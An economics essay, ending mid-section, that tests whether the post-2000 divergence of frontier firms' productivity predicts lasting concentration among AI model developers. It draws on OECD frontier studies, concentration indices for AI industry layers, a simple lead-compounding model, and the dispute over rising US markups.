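# Does the Divergence of Frontier Firms Predict Lasting Concentration Among AI Developers?

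## Stating the prediction so that it can be tested

Since about 2000, the most productive firms in many industries have pulled away from the rest. Some studies of the same period also find that prices have risen further above costs, sales have become concentrated in fewer firms, and good methods have spread more slowly from the leading firms to others. Economists dispute parts of this evidence, some of them sharply.

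Many people think artificial intelligence looks like the next case. A few AI developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), are ahead of the others. The prediction is that they will keep and widen their lead, as leading firms elsewhere have done. This could well be right, but it is too vague to test as stated. "Ahead" could mean having better models, more customers or more money, and "as leading firms elsewhere have done" covers several findings, some of which could hold without the others.

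### The vocabulary

Productivity is output per unit of input. The simplest measure, labour productivity, is a firm's value added (its sales minus what it spent on outside materials and services) divided by its number of workers. A firm can raise that figure just by buying more machines, so economists also calculate multi-factor productivity (MFP), the output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not account for. MFP reflects better technology, but also good management, skilled staff and anything else the accounts missed.

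Much of what the accounts miss is intangible capital, meaning investment without physical form, such as software, data, research, brands and the way a company organises its work. Unlike an oven, which serves one bakery, a stock-control program can run in a thousand shops at almost no extra cost, so a firm with a thousand shops gains far more from writing one than a firm with one shop.

The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a central source on the gap between firms, uses company accounts from 24 countries. It defines frontier firms as those in the top 5% of their industry, across all those countries, in a given year, and calls all other firms laggards. (Some other studies use "laggards" only for the bottom 40%.) Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity grew several times as fast at the frontier as among the laggards. The method matters for AI because the researchers redrew the list of frontier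 firms every year, so a widening gap between the two groups does not mean that the same firms stayed on top.

Diffusion is the spread of techniques and know-how from leading firms to others. It should help laggards improve, since copying is usually easier than inventing.

A markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so a markup of 1.2 means a price 20% above that cost. Markups are hard to separate from productivity because company accounts record revenue, not physical output. A steelmaker that sells the same tonnage at a higher price looks more productive in its accounts.

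Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market in which four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a market with only one. American competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.8 in the example.

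A high HHI is not proof that firms can overcharge. The index also rises when a better firm wins customers from worse ones.

### Which part of the AI industry

AI reaches its users through several separate markets, or layers. Chipmakers supply the hardware. Cloud companies install it in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power and large amounts of data to train general-purpose models, and other firms build applications on those models, such as coding assistants and customer-service bots. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count data tools as a further layer in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, written for the Bank for International Settlements.

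The prediction is about which companies lead in the model layer, though some companies work in most layers at once. Frost and colleagues put Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in that group, while OpenAI and Anthropic are at the front in models but have little to sell in chips or cloud. Owning data centres might help a developer keep a lead in models, but that would be a cause of the predicted outcome, not part of it.

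Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI for each layer of the AI industry. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100. The specialised memory scores 4,174, cloud services 1,410, and the use of leading AI models 1,149. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. That seems a fair description of July 2026, but figures from a single date cannot settle the prediction, which is about where the model layer is heading.

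The figure of 1,149 also needs care because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models, so it leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot through its maker's own app. Akimitsu also gives an index based on how many leading models each AI developer released, which is about 490 for 2025. Grouping the AI developers by country instead gives about 5,539 for the first part of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. These figures for the same layer range from about 490 to 5,539 without any arithmetical error, so a claim about concentration means very little until it specifies whose share it measures, and of what.

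### Four links

Reasoning from the older firms to AI developers is an argument from precedent, and it needs four things to be true:

1. Firms really did diverge after 2000, and the gap is not an artefact of measurement.
2. An identifiable mechanism caused the divergence.
3. That mechanism operates among AI developers.
4. It is strong enough there to make a lead grow, where a weaker version would only slow the followers down.

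The inference from the divergence of firms to a growing lead among AI developers depends on a chain of four links. If, purely for illustration, each link has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 24% chance of holding.

The main difficulty is specifying the mechanism. The OECD researchers offered two explanations. One was winner-take-most competition, in which a slightly better product wins most of the sales because a firm can copy digital goods at almost no cost and serve everybody. The other was a breakdown in diffusion, partly because know-how had become harder to copy and partly because regulation sheltered weak firms. They said their data could not separate the two. The first explanation carries over to AI, since a trained model can also be copied at almost no cost. But the rules that protect law firms and shops from competition, which the OECD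 linked to wider gaps in those trades, have no obvious counterpart among companies competing to release models.

If a link fails, the precedent no longer supports the conclusion, which could still be true for other reasons. The AI industry might become concentrated because of its own cost structure, as Korinek and Vipra argue from economies of scale and scope in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025).

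### Four outcomes

People also run together four different things that could come true.

One is the gap in capability between the best developer and a follower, measured in months or in points on some scale of ability. The choice of unit matters because the gap can shrink in months while staying the same in points. If the best models gain 12 points a year, a follower 6 points behind is six months behind. If progress then doubles in speed, the same 6 points amount to three months.

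A developer's share of sales can differ greatly from its relative capability. In a winner-take-most market, a follower whose model is almost as good as the leader's may still sell very little. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured capability and usage separately. On LM Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the 50th shrank by 66%. In OpenRouter's traffic, the effective number of developers (the inverse of the HHI, as above) grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Both results go against the prediction. But the usage figure counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, regardless of their price, so it cannot stand in for revenue.

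Turnover is the rate at which leading firms lose their place to others. The four-firm market with an HHI of 2,600 keeps that score even if the two big firms and the two small firms swap places every year, so a market can stay concentrated without having a lasting leader. Something similar may be happening in AI. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which developers offer the best available quality at a given price. It reports that the number of such developers rose from 2 to 8 in three years and that a developer typically holds this position for only a few months. It also calls the market highly oligopolistic.

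A developer well ahead in capability can still make little profit if rivals keep forcing prices down or its chip suppliers take most of the gains. The brief's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer with a middling model can also make good profits if its customers find it inconvenient to switch.

Lasting concentration, in the plain sense, means that a few developers hold most of the sales and that they are the same developers year after year. People usually expect it because of a growing gap in capability, and the leaders' profits might pay for them to stay ahead. A testable version of the prediction is that, over the coming years, the leaders' capability gap over followers will widen, their combined share of sales will rise or stay high, and the same developers will remain at the top.

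### When does a lead compound?

A lead persists if it closes slowly. It compounds if being ahead makes it grow. A small formula keeps the two apart:

L(next) = (1 + a − d) × L

L is the lead now and L(next) is the lead one period later. The gain from being ahead is a. The leader may gain because its customers pay for a larger training run, or because its models help its staff build the next ones. The catch-up rate, d, is the fraction of the lead that followers close in a period by hiring the leader's staff, reading published research, spending more, or training on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). The two cases below each start from a lead of ten months.

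| Period | a = 0.1, d = 0.3 | a = 0.3, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 16.1 |

In the left-hand case, about a third of the lead remains after five periods. In the right-hand case, the lead has grown by about 61%. Being ahead helps the leader in both cases, since a is above zero. Many arguments about AI go wrong by treating evidence that leaders enjoy some advantage as evidence of compounding. Such evidence shows only that a is positive, while compounding needs a to be larger than d. With a = 0.25 and d = 0.30, the lead shrinks but persists, with 77% of it left after five periods.

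All these values are invented, and the formula is meant to organise the evidence, not to estimate anything. It holds a and d constant, although leaders could lower d by keeping their methods secret. It also has no term for further luck or spending. If the leader in the left-hand case gained two new months each period from spending alone, its lead would stay at ten months indefinitely without any compounding. A flat gap on a chart is therefore weak evidence about a.

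The OECD researchers estimated something close to d in the older data, namely how much faster a firm grows the further it is behind the frontier. Their coefficient fell from 0.15 in 1997–2000 to 0.11 in 2010–14, so the average laggard needed about 4.3 years to close half its gap in the earlier period and about 6 in the later one. Laggards were catching up in this sense throughout, but the average gap still widened because the frontier kept moving. For AI developers, Raman and colleagues found that a gap 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. This coefficient of 0.48 can't be compared with 0.11, because it is per release and per category of task, not per year and per firm.

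Raman and colleagues also prove a result about the opposite extreme. If extra investment yields less and less, and followers always improve by at least some fixed fraction of their gap, every gap eventually shrinks to nothing. The proof is sound, but it assumes catch-up. Someone who expects compounding will reply that being ahead in AI development makes the next step easier.

### Many old firms, a few young ones

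The main difficulty with the inference is that the two sides of the comparison differ so much in size. In the OECD data, the typical industry had about 2,000 firms, about 80 of them at the frontier. The brief on AI markets counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, so a frontier of five per cent would contain about two firms. An average over 80 firms in each of dozens of industries can reveal a tendency, but the results of two firms, or eight, can vary widely for reasons particular to those firms.

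Most of those older firms were also users of technology. A leading retailer pulls ahead because it uses software better than its rivals do, and it guards the knowledge of how to do so. An AI developer makes the technology and sells it to anyone who pays, including the retailer's rivals. The two kinds of divergence can therefore occur independently. If eight evenly matched developers sold to an economy in which only the best-run firms got much out of AI, the gap among users would widen without any developer having a significant lead.

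The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the distinction between using AI and developing it matters. Firms that adopted older, non-generative kinds of AI showed no significant rise in market power. Firms that patented AI inventions showed faster markup growth, particularly in the information and communication sector, where AI is a product for sale. This gives the prediction a little support among AI developers, the firms it concerns. These findings are correlations, however, and a firm can hold AI patents without having trained a general-purpose model.

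The last mismatch is that the divergence studies cover mostly established industries, while the market for general-purpose models is a few years old. Frost and colleagues cite work by the economists Beraja and Buera on how innovative industries tend to develop, with fierce competition at first, then many exits, then concentration. If AI follows that path, today's crowded frontier is to be expected even if the prediction is correct.

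## Measuring the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest

The best-known evidence that the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest widened after 2000 is an OECD study by the economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal. If the gap did not widen, there is no precedent to apply to AI developers.

Their company accounts come from Orbis, a commercial database that the publisher Bureau van Dijk compiles from sources such as credit-rating agencies and central banks. They used data from 1997 to 2014 and left out farming and finance. Orbis covers small firms unevenly, so they kept only firms that averaged more than 20 employees over their time in the data.

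They sorted the firms into two-digit industries, the broad headings of the official classification, such as basic metals or retail trade. The frontier was the top 5% of firms in each industry across all 24 countries, which came to about 80 firms in a typical industry but 400 to 500 in retail or construction. Google, Samsung and BMW were at the frontier of their industries. In 2013 a frontier manufacturer produced about 3.6 times as much value added per worker as the average firm below the frontier.

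### How wide the gap grew

Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity grew at these average rates:

| | Frontier firms, per year | All other firms, per year | Widening of the gap over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | about 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | about 47% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The yearly rates are changes in logarithms, so they add up over time. In manufacturing, 2.2 points a year for 12 years makes 26.4 points, and e^0.264 is 1.30. In services, the sum is 38.4 points, and e^0.384 is 1.47. These figures are the factors by which the productivity ratio between frontier firms and the rest grew. Frontier manufacturers were already about 2.8 times as productive as the rest in 2001, and a 30% increase brought that ratio to about 3.6.

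The 12-year average covers two periods with different growth rates. Up to 2007, productivity grew by 4–5% a year at frontier firms and by about 1% at other firms. From 2008, frontier growth slowed to around 1% a year and the other firms' productivity stopped growing. The gap kept widening, but at less than a third of its earlier rate, and about three quarters of it already existed in 2007. Extending the trend up to 2007 would have greatly overestimated the gap in 2013.

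A compounding lead instead widens faster as it grows. These figures show no sign of acceleration, though the financial crisis clouds the comparison because it hurt strong and weak firms alike.

### Capital, prices and what is left over

Extra equipment and higher prices can both raise value added per worker, so the OECD researchers tried to remove their effects and see how much of the gap remained.

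To account for capital, they estimated how much output each industry typically gets from an extra worker and an extra unit of capital, then subtracted those contributions from each firm's output. The remainder is multifactor productivity (MFP). In manufacturing this step removed none of the gap, because firms below the frontier had added capital per worker slightly faster than the leaders had. In services the leaders added more capital, though before the crisis MFP accounted for more of the gap than capital did.

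To account for prices, they estimated each firm's markup from the share of its value added that goes to wages, an imperfect method, and subtracted the markup as well. In manufacturing, markups did not explain the gap. In services, frontier firms raised their markups relative to other firms before the crisis, especially after 2005, and then lost much of the increase. Markups account for about a third of the services gap that opened before the crisis, and less than a third over the whole period.

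Measured capital and markups therefore account for at most a third of the services gap and almost none of the manufacturing gap. The researchers suspect that the rest is technology "broadly defined". The definition has to be broad because the remainder includes intangible capital that company accounts miss. A retailer that spent ten years improving its logistics would have higher measured MFP even if it had no technology that its rivals lacked.

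### The gap in ICT services

The researchers looked for winner-take-most competition in information and communication services, where products are easiest to copy, and found three patterns that were weaker or absent in other industries.

Sales had shifted towards the most productive firms. In ICT services, the sales of the most productive 2% of firms grew by 14% on average, against 7% for the same group in other services. Sales of the top 5% grew by 6% in ICT services and 3.5% in other services. Across services as a whole, headcount at frontier firms grew at about the same pace as at other firms. One would expect this pattern from firms that sell copies of a product, because they can sell much more without hiring many more people.

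A 2019 version of the OECD study estimates that the gap in multifactor productivity between leading firms and the rest widened by about 2.0% a year in manufacturing, 2.9% in services generally and 5.5% in "data services", a small industry of data processing, hosting and web portals that includes Google.

And within data services, the top 2% pulled away even from the firms just below them, by another 2.2% a year.

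Data services are the part of the study that most resembles the AI industry, but they also have the least data behind them. The estimate rests on about 3,100 yearly firm records, against some 485,000 for services as a whole. That is fewer than 250 firms a year, so "the top 2%" means five companies at most, and Google alone could easily account for the result. The gap in data services remains after correcting for markups, but the researchers warn that the available methods for separating price, quality and quantity are especially weak for ICT.

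### Catch-up slowed down

The regression that produced the earlier catch-up figures of 0.15 and 0.11 is the part of the study most relevant to AI leads. For each firm in each year, the researchers related MFP growth to the firm's distance from the frontier the year before, controlling for the frontier's own growth, the firm's size, age and industry, and conditions in its country that year. The coefficient on distance is the fraction of the gap that a typical firm closes in a year, other things equal.

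A firm half as productive as the frontier has a log productivity gap of 0.69. In the late 1990s the coefficient on this gap was 0.147, so the gap added about 10 percentage points to the firm's yearly productivity growth. By 2010–14 the coefficient had fallen almost 30%, to 0.106, and the boost was about 7 points. Most of the fall had happened by 2007. With markups removed from MFP, the coefficient fell more steeply, from 0.191 to 0.104.

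Firms further behind still grew faster in every period and on every measure, but the advantage of being behind shrank over time. In the earlier lead formula, d fell, so convergence slowed. A lead would compound only if a, the leader's gain from being ahead, exceeded the remaining d, and the study did not measure a.

Slower convergence can, however, look a lot like compounding for a decade or so. Suppose the frontier moves ahead by a fixed amount p each year, however large the gap is, while the rest close a fraction d of it:

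gap(next) = (1 − d) × gap + p

The gap then settles at p/d. If d falls, the gap widens for some years and levels off at a higher value. If the gap starts at 1.0 in logarithms, roughly that of manufacturing in 2001, and was stable at the old d of 0.147, then p is also 0.147. If d then follows its estimated path, the gap reaches about 1.2 by 2013. If d stays at 0.106 after that, the gap levels off at about 1.39.

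The researchers found that the MFP gap widened by about 2.3 points a year, or 0.28 over the 12 years. With *a* set to zero throughout, slower catch-up alone produces about 0.20 of that. This rough calculation ignores new firms, closures and firms that move between the two groups, but it means that slower catch-up can explain most of the divergence without compounding. It also means that a reader can't tell the two cases apart from a chart that ends while the gap is still widening.

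The researchers also simulated 1,000 artificial firms. With a steady catch-up rate of 0.15, and weak firms closing down as they should, the frontier did not pull away from the rest. It did pull away when catch-up weakened over time and weak firms survived more easily. But that run cut the catch-up rate by 20% every two years, or two thirds in a decade, which is far more than the fall the researchers had measured, so the simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can work but poor evidence of how large its effect is.

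Temporary swings in firms' results bias the coefficient upward. A firm with a single bad year looks far behind, then seems to catch up when business returns to normal. Some of the measured catch-up is surely of this kind, so the true rates are probably lower than 0.15 and 0.11. This bias could explain the fall between the two periods only if firms' results had also become less erratic.

### Who was at the frontier

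In services, 33% of the frontier firms of 2001–03 had also been at the frontier two years earlier, compared with 43% of those of 2011–13. The researchers call this entrenchment. Newcomers also came from closer to the top. Over the same period, the share of all frontier firms that had been in the top fifth of their industry two years earlier rose from half to 63%.

Of the frontier firms of 2011–13, 57% had not been at the frontier two years earlier, and more than a third had come from outside the top fifth. That is high turnover for a group described as pulling away from other firms. Some of it may be artificial, since a firm that Orbis began to cover during those two years could look like a newcomer.

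In services in 2011–13, about 55% of frontier firms had been on the frontier a year earlier. If every frontier firm had the same chance of staying and none returned after dropping out, about 30% would have been there two years earlier (0.55 × 0.55). The actual share was 43%, so the frontier probably consists of a core of firms that stay or soon return and others that reach it briefly in a good year. An average over the whole frontier hides the persistence of this core, which matters most for predictions about particular companies.

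### How the measurement can mislead

The researchers measured output by sales rather than quantities. They adjusted sales for average prices in each industry, but a firm that raises its prices faster than its rivals still looks more productive. Most of the gap remained after they removed markups, so these price rises do not explain all of it. Multinationals can also distort the measure by booking profits in a low-tax country, where a small office can then look extremely productive. The gap remained when the researchers dropped subsidiaries from the data, so profit shifting alone does not explain it.

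Orbis covers more firms over time, and the firms it adds tend to be smaller and less productive. If the frontier were defined as the top 5% of firms each year, it would include weaker firms in later years, and the measured gap would be too small. The researchers therefore fixed the number of frontier firms in each industry at 5% of the industry's median yearly number of firms.

Fixing the number of frontier firms while the pool of firms grows makes the frontier group more select over time, which exaggerates the gap. With the number fixed, the MFP gap widened by 2.0% a year in manufacturing and by 0.9 points more in services. When the frontier is instead the top 5% of firms each year, the manufacturing figure falls to 1.5% and the extra widening in services disappears, while the extra widening in data services hardly changes. The general divergence and the faster divergence in data services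 therefore hold under both definitions, but the finding that services as a whole diverged faster than manufacturing depends on fixing the number of firms.

Orbis covers European firms well, but its American firms are essentially all publicly traded. A global comparison therefore measures the world's best firms against a group with too few ordinary American firms. If European firms in general were falling behind American ones, some of that would show up as a widening gap between leaders and laggards. If that explained the whole gap, it should not appear within single countries. But other researchers found that productivity gaps between firms had also widened within most of the countries they studied.

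Because the researchers chose the frontier firms anew each year, luck could also widen the gap. If a hundred firms never improved but their yearly luck became more erratic, the top five would still look better every year. Averaging each firm's productivity over several years would shrink a gap caused by luck, but when the researchers used three-year averages, the gap in manufacturing widened faster, at 2.5% a year. They also calculated that luck alone could produce the observed divergence only if firms' yearly growth varied about twice as much as it does.

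### The firms at the bottom

Official records that cover nearly every firm avoid some of these problems. Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, used such records from 13 countries for 1995 to 2014. The records are confidential, so the team wrote one program that ran separately on each country's data and returned only averages for groups of firms. The paper defines laggards as the least productive 40% of firms in an industry and the frontier as the top 10% within the same country.

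The OECD study left out most of these laggards because its cut-off was 20 employees. The bottom tenth of firms averaged about 6 employees and the next three tenths about 12. Together they employed almost 30% of workers but produced less than 12% of output. They were also younger than other firms, which suggests that many were start-ups rather than failing old firms.

The frontier's productivity can rise over time even though most firms in it later become less productive. In these records, firms in the top tenth typically lost about 16% of their labour productivity over the following year, while firms in the bottom tenth that survived gained about 46%. Much of this is luck evening out, and the second figure excludes firms that closed.

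The catch-up coefficient in MFP for these laggards was 0.135, close to the OECD figures even though the firms were different and the frontier was national. The coefficient was higher for younger firms. The team estimated that a group of laggards averaging 5 years old closed about 18% of its gap in a year, compared with about 10% for a group averaging 15 years old.

Berlingieri and colleagues also found slower catch-up in industries that rely heavily on digital technology or skilled staff, especially in countries where workers' education fits their jobs badly or where small firms pay much more than large ones to borrow. They found that catch-up had weakened over time too, so the OECD result does not depend on quirks in the Orbis data. The slower catch-up in digital and skill-intensive industries gives some support to the view that AI followers will struggle, since AI development relies heavily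 on both, but lagging firms in those industries were still catching up.

### After 2014

The data in both studies end by 2014, before the current AI industry existed. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, by Lashkari and Pearce (*International Productivity Monitor*, 2026), covers more recent years, combining official industry statistics with the accounts of listed American manufacturers from 1987 to 2022. Labour productivity in the sector grew by about 3.5% a year until 2007 and hardly at all between 2010 and 2022.

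Whether leading firms escaped the slowdown depends on how leaders are defined. One study defined them as the top 10% of firms in each narrow industry and ranked firms in several ways. When it ranked them by employment or revenue, leaders and followers grew together before 2007 and stalled together afterwards.

When they ranked firms by productivity, as the OECD researchers had, they also found that the most productive firms kept growing while the others stagnated. The followers accounted for 88% of the slowdown in labour productivity. But in the four industries that had grown fastest before 2007, which include computers and electronics, even the most productive firms improved much more slowly than before.

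The most productive firms were a different group from the largest ones. They were smaller, changed more from one period to the next, and had so few of the workers and sales that their growth barely affected the total. Lashkari and Pearce conclude that the gap between leading firms and the rest cannot explain the sector's slowdown. The OECD researchers had reached nearly the opposite view, finding that industries with faster divergence had weaker overall productivity growth, by about 0.6 points a year at the average pace of divergence. Both results can be true, since a widening gap and weak industry productivity growth may have a common cause, such as followers who have stopped learning.

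For the prediction about AI, the difference between the two rankings matters more than the dispute over the slowdown. Lasting concentration among AI developers would require the same firms to be large, stay on top and pull ahead, and few American manufacturers combined all three. The large ones tended to keep their rank but did not pull ahead, while the firms that did pull ahead were small and were often replaced by others.

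The evidence covers only listed manufacturing firms in one country, and the OECD researchers found less divergence in manufacturing than in data services. It is also based on revenue, so there is the same risk of mistaking higher prices for higher productivity.

Lashkari and Pearce also found that research spending per worker rose among both leaders and followers, but that it raised productivity less than before. Across whole industries, the estimated effect of research spending on later productivity is a third to a half smaller when the data cover 1987 to 2022 than when they stop in 2006. The results for individual firms also suggest a decline but are less consistent. If the decline is real, a leader that outspends its rivals on research gains a smaller lead for the same money than it once did.

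*Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (van Ark, 2026) reviews research suggesting that the gap between leading and lagging firms in Europe has kept growing and that AI adoption may be widening it. It also reports that growth at the global frontier has held up and may have sped up recently, in part because of AI. In its comparison of output per hour, however, "frontier" means the United States as a whole. The euro area was $9 an hour behind in 2018 and $21 behind in 2025. This gap between economies could widen even if every American firm improved at the same rate and no group of leaders pulled away from the rest.

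## Judging the evidence on rising markups

Markups explained at most a third of the productivity gap in the OECD's frontier study, but they still matter to the prediction about AI developers because a developer that can charge far above its costs can use the profits to pay for its next lead. If the leading firms of the past forty years gained that kind of pricing power, the leading AI developers might too.

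The best-known study found that the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Other economists applied the same method to more of the same data and found a much smaller rise. Both groups had to estimate markups, because companies publish their sales and total costs but not the cost of making one more unit.

### Calculating a markup from company accounts

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, describe three ways to estimate markups without data on marginal cost. The first, the accounting approach, treats average cost as marginal cost and calculates the markup from the profit margin, which gives the wrong answer for any firm with large fixed costs. The second, the demand approach, estimates how customers respond to prices, then finds the marginal cost at which the firm's actual price would be the most profitable.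 Economists have used it for cars, breakfast cereal and beer. It requires prices and quantities for every product, plus a theory of how the firms compete, so nobody can use it for a whole economy over sixty years.

De Loecker and his co-authors chose the production approach, which the economist Robert Hall introduced in the 1980s. It needs only company accounts and an estimate of how production responds to inputs:

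markup = output elasticity of a variable input × (sales ÷ spending on that input)

An input is variable if a firm can quickly change how much of it to buy, as it can with raw materials but not with factories. The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input. The formula assumes that the firm produces as cheaply as it can and cannot influence the input's price.

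A hypothetical manufacturer has sales of $100 million and spends $60 million on materials and production wages. The elasticity of its output with respect to these inputs is 0.85, so making 1% more output takes about 1.18% more of them (1 ÷ 0.85), which costs about $0.71 million. The extra output sells for $1 million. The price is therefore about 1.42 times marginal cost, which matches the formula (0.85 × 100/60).

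The accounts give the sales and the spending, but the elasticity has to be estimated statistically from data on many firms, and researchers have to decide which costs count as variable. Suppose the manufacturer also spends $20 million on overhead, such as advertising and its head office.

| Assumption | Elasticity | Variable spending | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.85 | $60m | 1.42 |
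| Lower elasticity | 0.75 | $60m | 1.25 |
| Higher elasticity | 0.95 | $60m | 1.58 |
| Overhead counts as variable, same elasticity | 0.85 | $80m | 1.06 |
| Overhead counts as variable, higher elasticity | 0.95 | $80m | 1.19 |

The same accounts can show a price 6% above marginal cost or 58% above it.

If the estimated elasticity is wrong by the same proportion every year, the estimated markup has the wrong level but the right growth rate. The trend is wrong when the true elasticity changes and the estimate does not change with it. Suppose that ten years earlier the manufacturer spent $68 million to make the same sales. With an elasticity of 0.85 in both years, its markup rose from 1.25 to 1.42. But if it replaced production workers with machines in the meantime, the elasticity may have fallen to 0.75, in which case its markup today is still 1.25.

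A firm can also have a high markup and a low profit. If the manufacturer pays another $15 million a year for its equipment, it earns $5 million on $100 million of sales while charging 42% above marginal cost.

### The rise from 1.21 to 1.61

De Loecker and colleagues applied the formula to Compustat, a database of the published accounts of listed American companies, for 1955 to 2016. In 2000 listed companies employed 29% of American private-sector workers. They used cost of goods sold, the accounting line for direct production costs, as the variable input. They estimated an elasticity for each broad sector and year, and weighted each firm's markup by its sales.

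The average markup was roughly stable until 1980 and then rose to 1.61, while the median did not change. Markups did not rise at most firms, but they rose sharply at the top of the distribution, and sales shifted towards high-markup firms, mostly within the same industry.

A shift in sales toward high-markup firms can raise the average markup without any firm changing its prices. If one firm has a markup of 1.2 and 80% of sales, and another has a markup of 2.0 and 20%, the average is 1.36. If the second firm's share grows to 40%, the average becomes 1.52. In the original results, about two thirds of the total rise came from shifts of this kind and about a third from firms raising their own markups.

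Rising overhead might explain higher markups, so the researchers also calculated profits after all costs. Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total cost between 1980 and 2016, but the average profit rate still rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. They concluded that firms had gained market power.

Those two averages allow a rough check on how much of the rise was profit. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, a review of the production approach, set out an identity that links the two:

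average cost ÷ marginal cost = markup × (1 − profit rate)

By this calculation, the ratio of average to marginal cost rose from about 1.20 in 1980 (1.21 × 0.99) to about 1.48 in 2016 (1.61 × 0.92). Roughly three quarters of the rise in markups therefore covered the wider gap between average and marginal costs, and a quarter became profit. Multiplying averages is crude, because the identity holds firm by firm. But even the original numbers fit an economy with much larger economies of scale better than one with much larger profits.

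### The records that the code left out

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) tried to reproduce these results in a comment with the same title as the article it criticises, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They found that the article's code dropped every yearly firm record that lacked a figure for capital (33,422 records) or for overhead (another 63,572), which together removed 27% of the data. The article mentions neither restriction.

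Only the requirement that firms report overhead changes the results. The formula does not use overhead, and American accounting rules let companies decide whether to report it separately. About a fifth of listed firms do not, and Ford, Delta Air Lines and Citigroup have not always done so. Firms without an overhead figure had a ratio of sales to cost of goods sold about 44% lower than other firms in the same broad industry and year. The difference grew by about 1.5% a year, so leaving these firms out pushed the average up a little more each year.

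When Benkard and colleagues put the records back, the average rose gradually until 2008 and then jumped, ending close to the original figure. Nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance, and much of that was an artifact of how Compustat treats interest. It counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually excludes its interest expense from cost of goods sold. By this measure, the markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, went from 2.67 in 2011 to 21.3 in 2016. Finance also grew from 1% of sales in the database in 1955 to more than 15% in 2016, which gave these distorted figures increasing weight in the average.

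Little of the rise in markups remains without finance and insurance. The comparison with the original article is fair because the unstated restrictions had already removed 89% of that sector's sales.

| | De Loecker and colleagues | Benkard and colleagues, full sample without finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average markup | 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016 | Just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016 |
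| Median markup | Unchanged | Slightly lower |
| Markups within firms | Rose | Fell |
| Sales moving to high-markup firms | Yes | Yes, by more than enough to offset the fall within firms |
| Top tenth of markups | Rose sharply | Rose about half as much |

The starting years differ, so the contrast in the first row is somewhat too strong if markups rose in the early 1980s. The row on markups within firms matters most for the prediction, because existing firms' own markups should have risen if those firms had gained power over prices. In the fuller data, they fell on average.

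The average markup also depends on how firms are weighted. A high-markup firm has large sales relative to its costs, so weighting by sales gives it more influence than weighting by costs. In the two-firm example, switching to cost weights lowers the averages from 1.36 and 1.52 to 1.30 and 1.43. Some economists argue that cost weights are correct. When Benkard and colleagues applied them to the full sample, they found little or no change in markups over time.

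The article gives no reason for leaving the firms out, but there may have been one. A company that does not list its overhead separately may have included some of it in cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look lower than that of a company that separates the two. That would explain why the gap between the two groups widened as overhead grew across the economy. Benkard and colleagues looked for systematic problems in these records and found none. But if some companies did include overhead in cost of goods sold, the full sample mixes two definitions of variable cost, and the true rise lies somewhere between the two estimates.

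### The reply and the rejoinder

De Loecker and his co-authors replied in October 2025 that the new results are "entirely driven by outliers" in the pharmaceutical industry, as quoted by Benkard and colleagues. The full sample includes some small drug companies, possibly biotechnology start-ups, that sell very little and therefore have very low measured markups.

Benkard and colleagues tested the claim that a few bad records in the pharmaceutical industry had produced the flat trend. They removed the industry from every step of the calculation, and the results barely changed. They say the reply removed only the industry's low-markup firms and kept the extreme high-markup ones, which would raise the average in almost any data. The code for the reply is not public, so nobody else can check which firms it removed. Still, if the bad records had produced the flat trend, removing the industry should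 have brought the rise back.

The original article also included a check against official census data for manufacturing, retail and wholesale. In wholesale, the census markups fell from 14 in 1982 to 6 in 2012, while the Compustat markups stayed near 1.15. A markup of 14 times marginal cost is implausible, so the census figures for that sector are weak evidence either way. In manufacturing, where the comparison makes more sense, changes in the census figures track the full sample more closely than the restricted one.

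Benkard and colleagues have the better case on the replication itself. They showed that the method and data described in the article do not produce its result. But they did not show that the method is sound, and their own figure of 1.35 depends on the same formula.

### Why the same data give different answers

Fernald and colleagues call estimating a markup "an exercise in naming a residual". Economists compare what an input contributes to production with what the firm spends on it and call the difference the markup, so any mistake in the data or the assumptions also ends up in the estimate.

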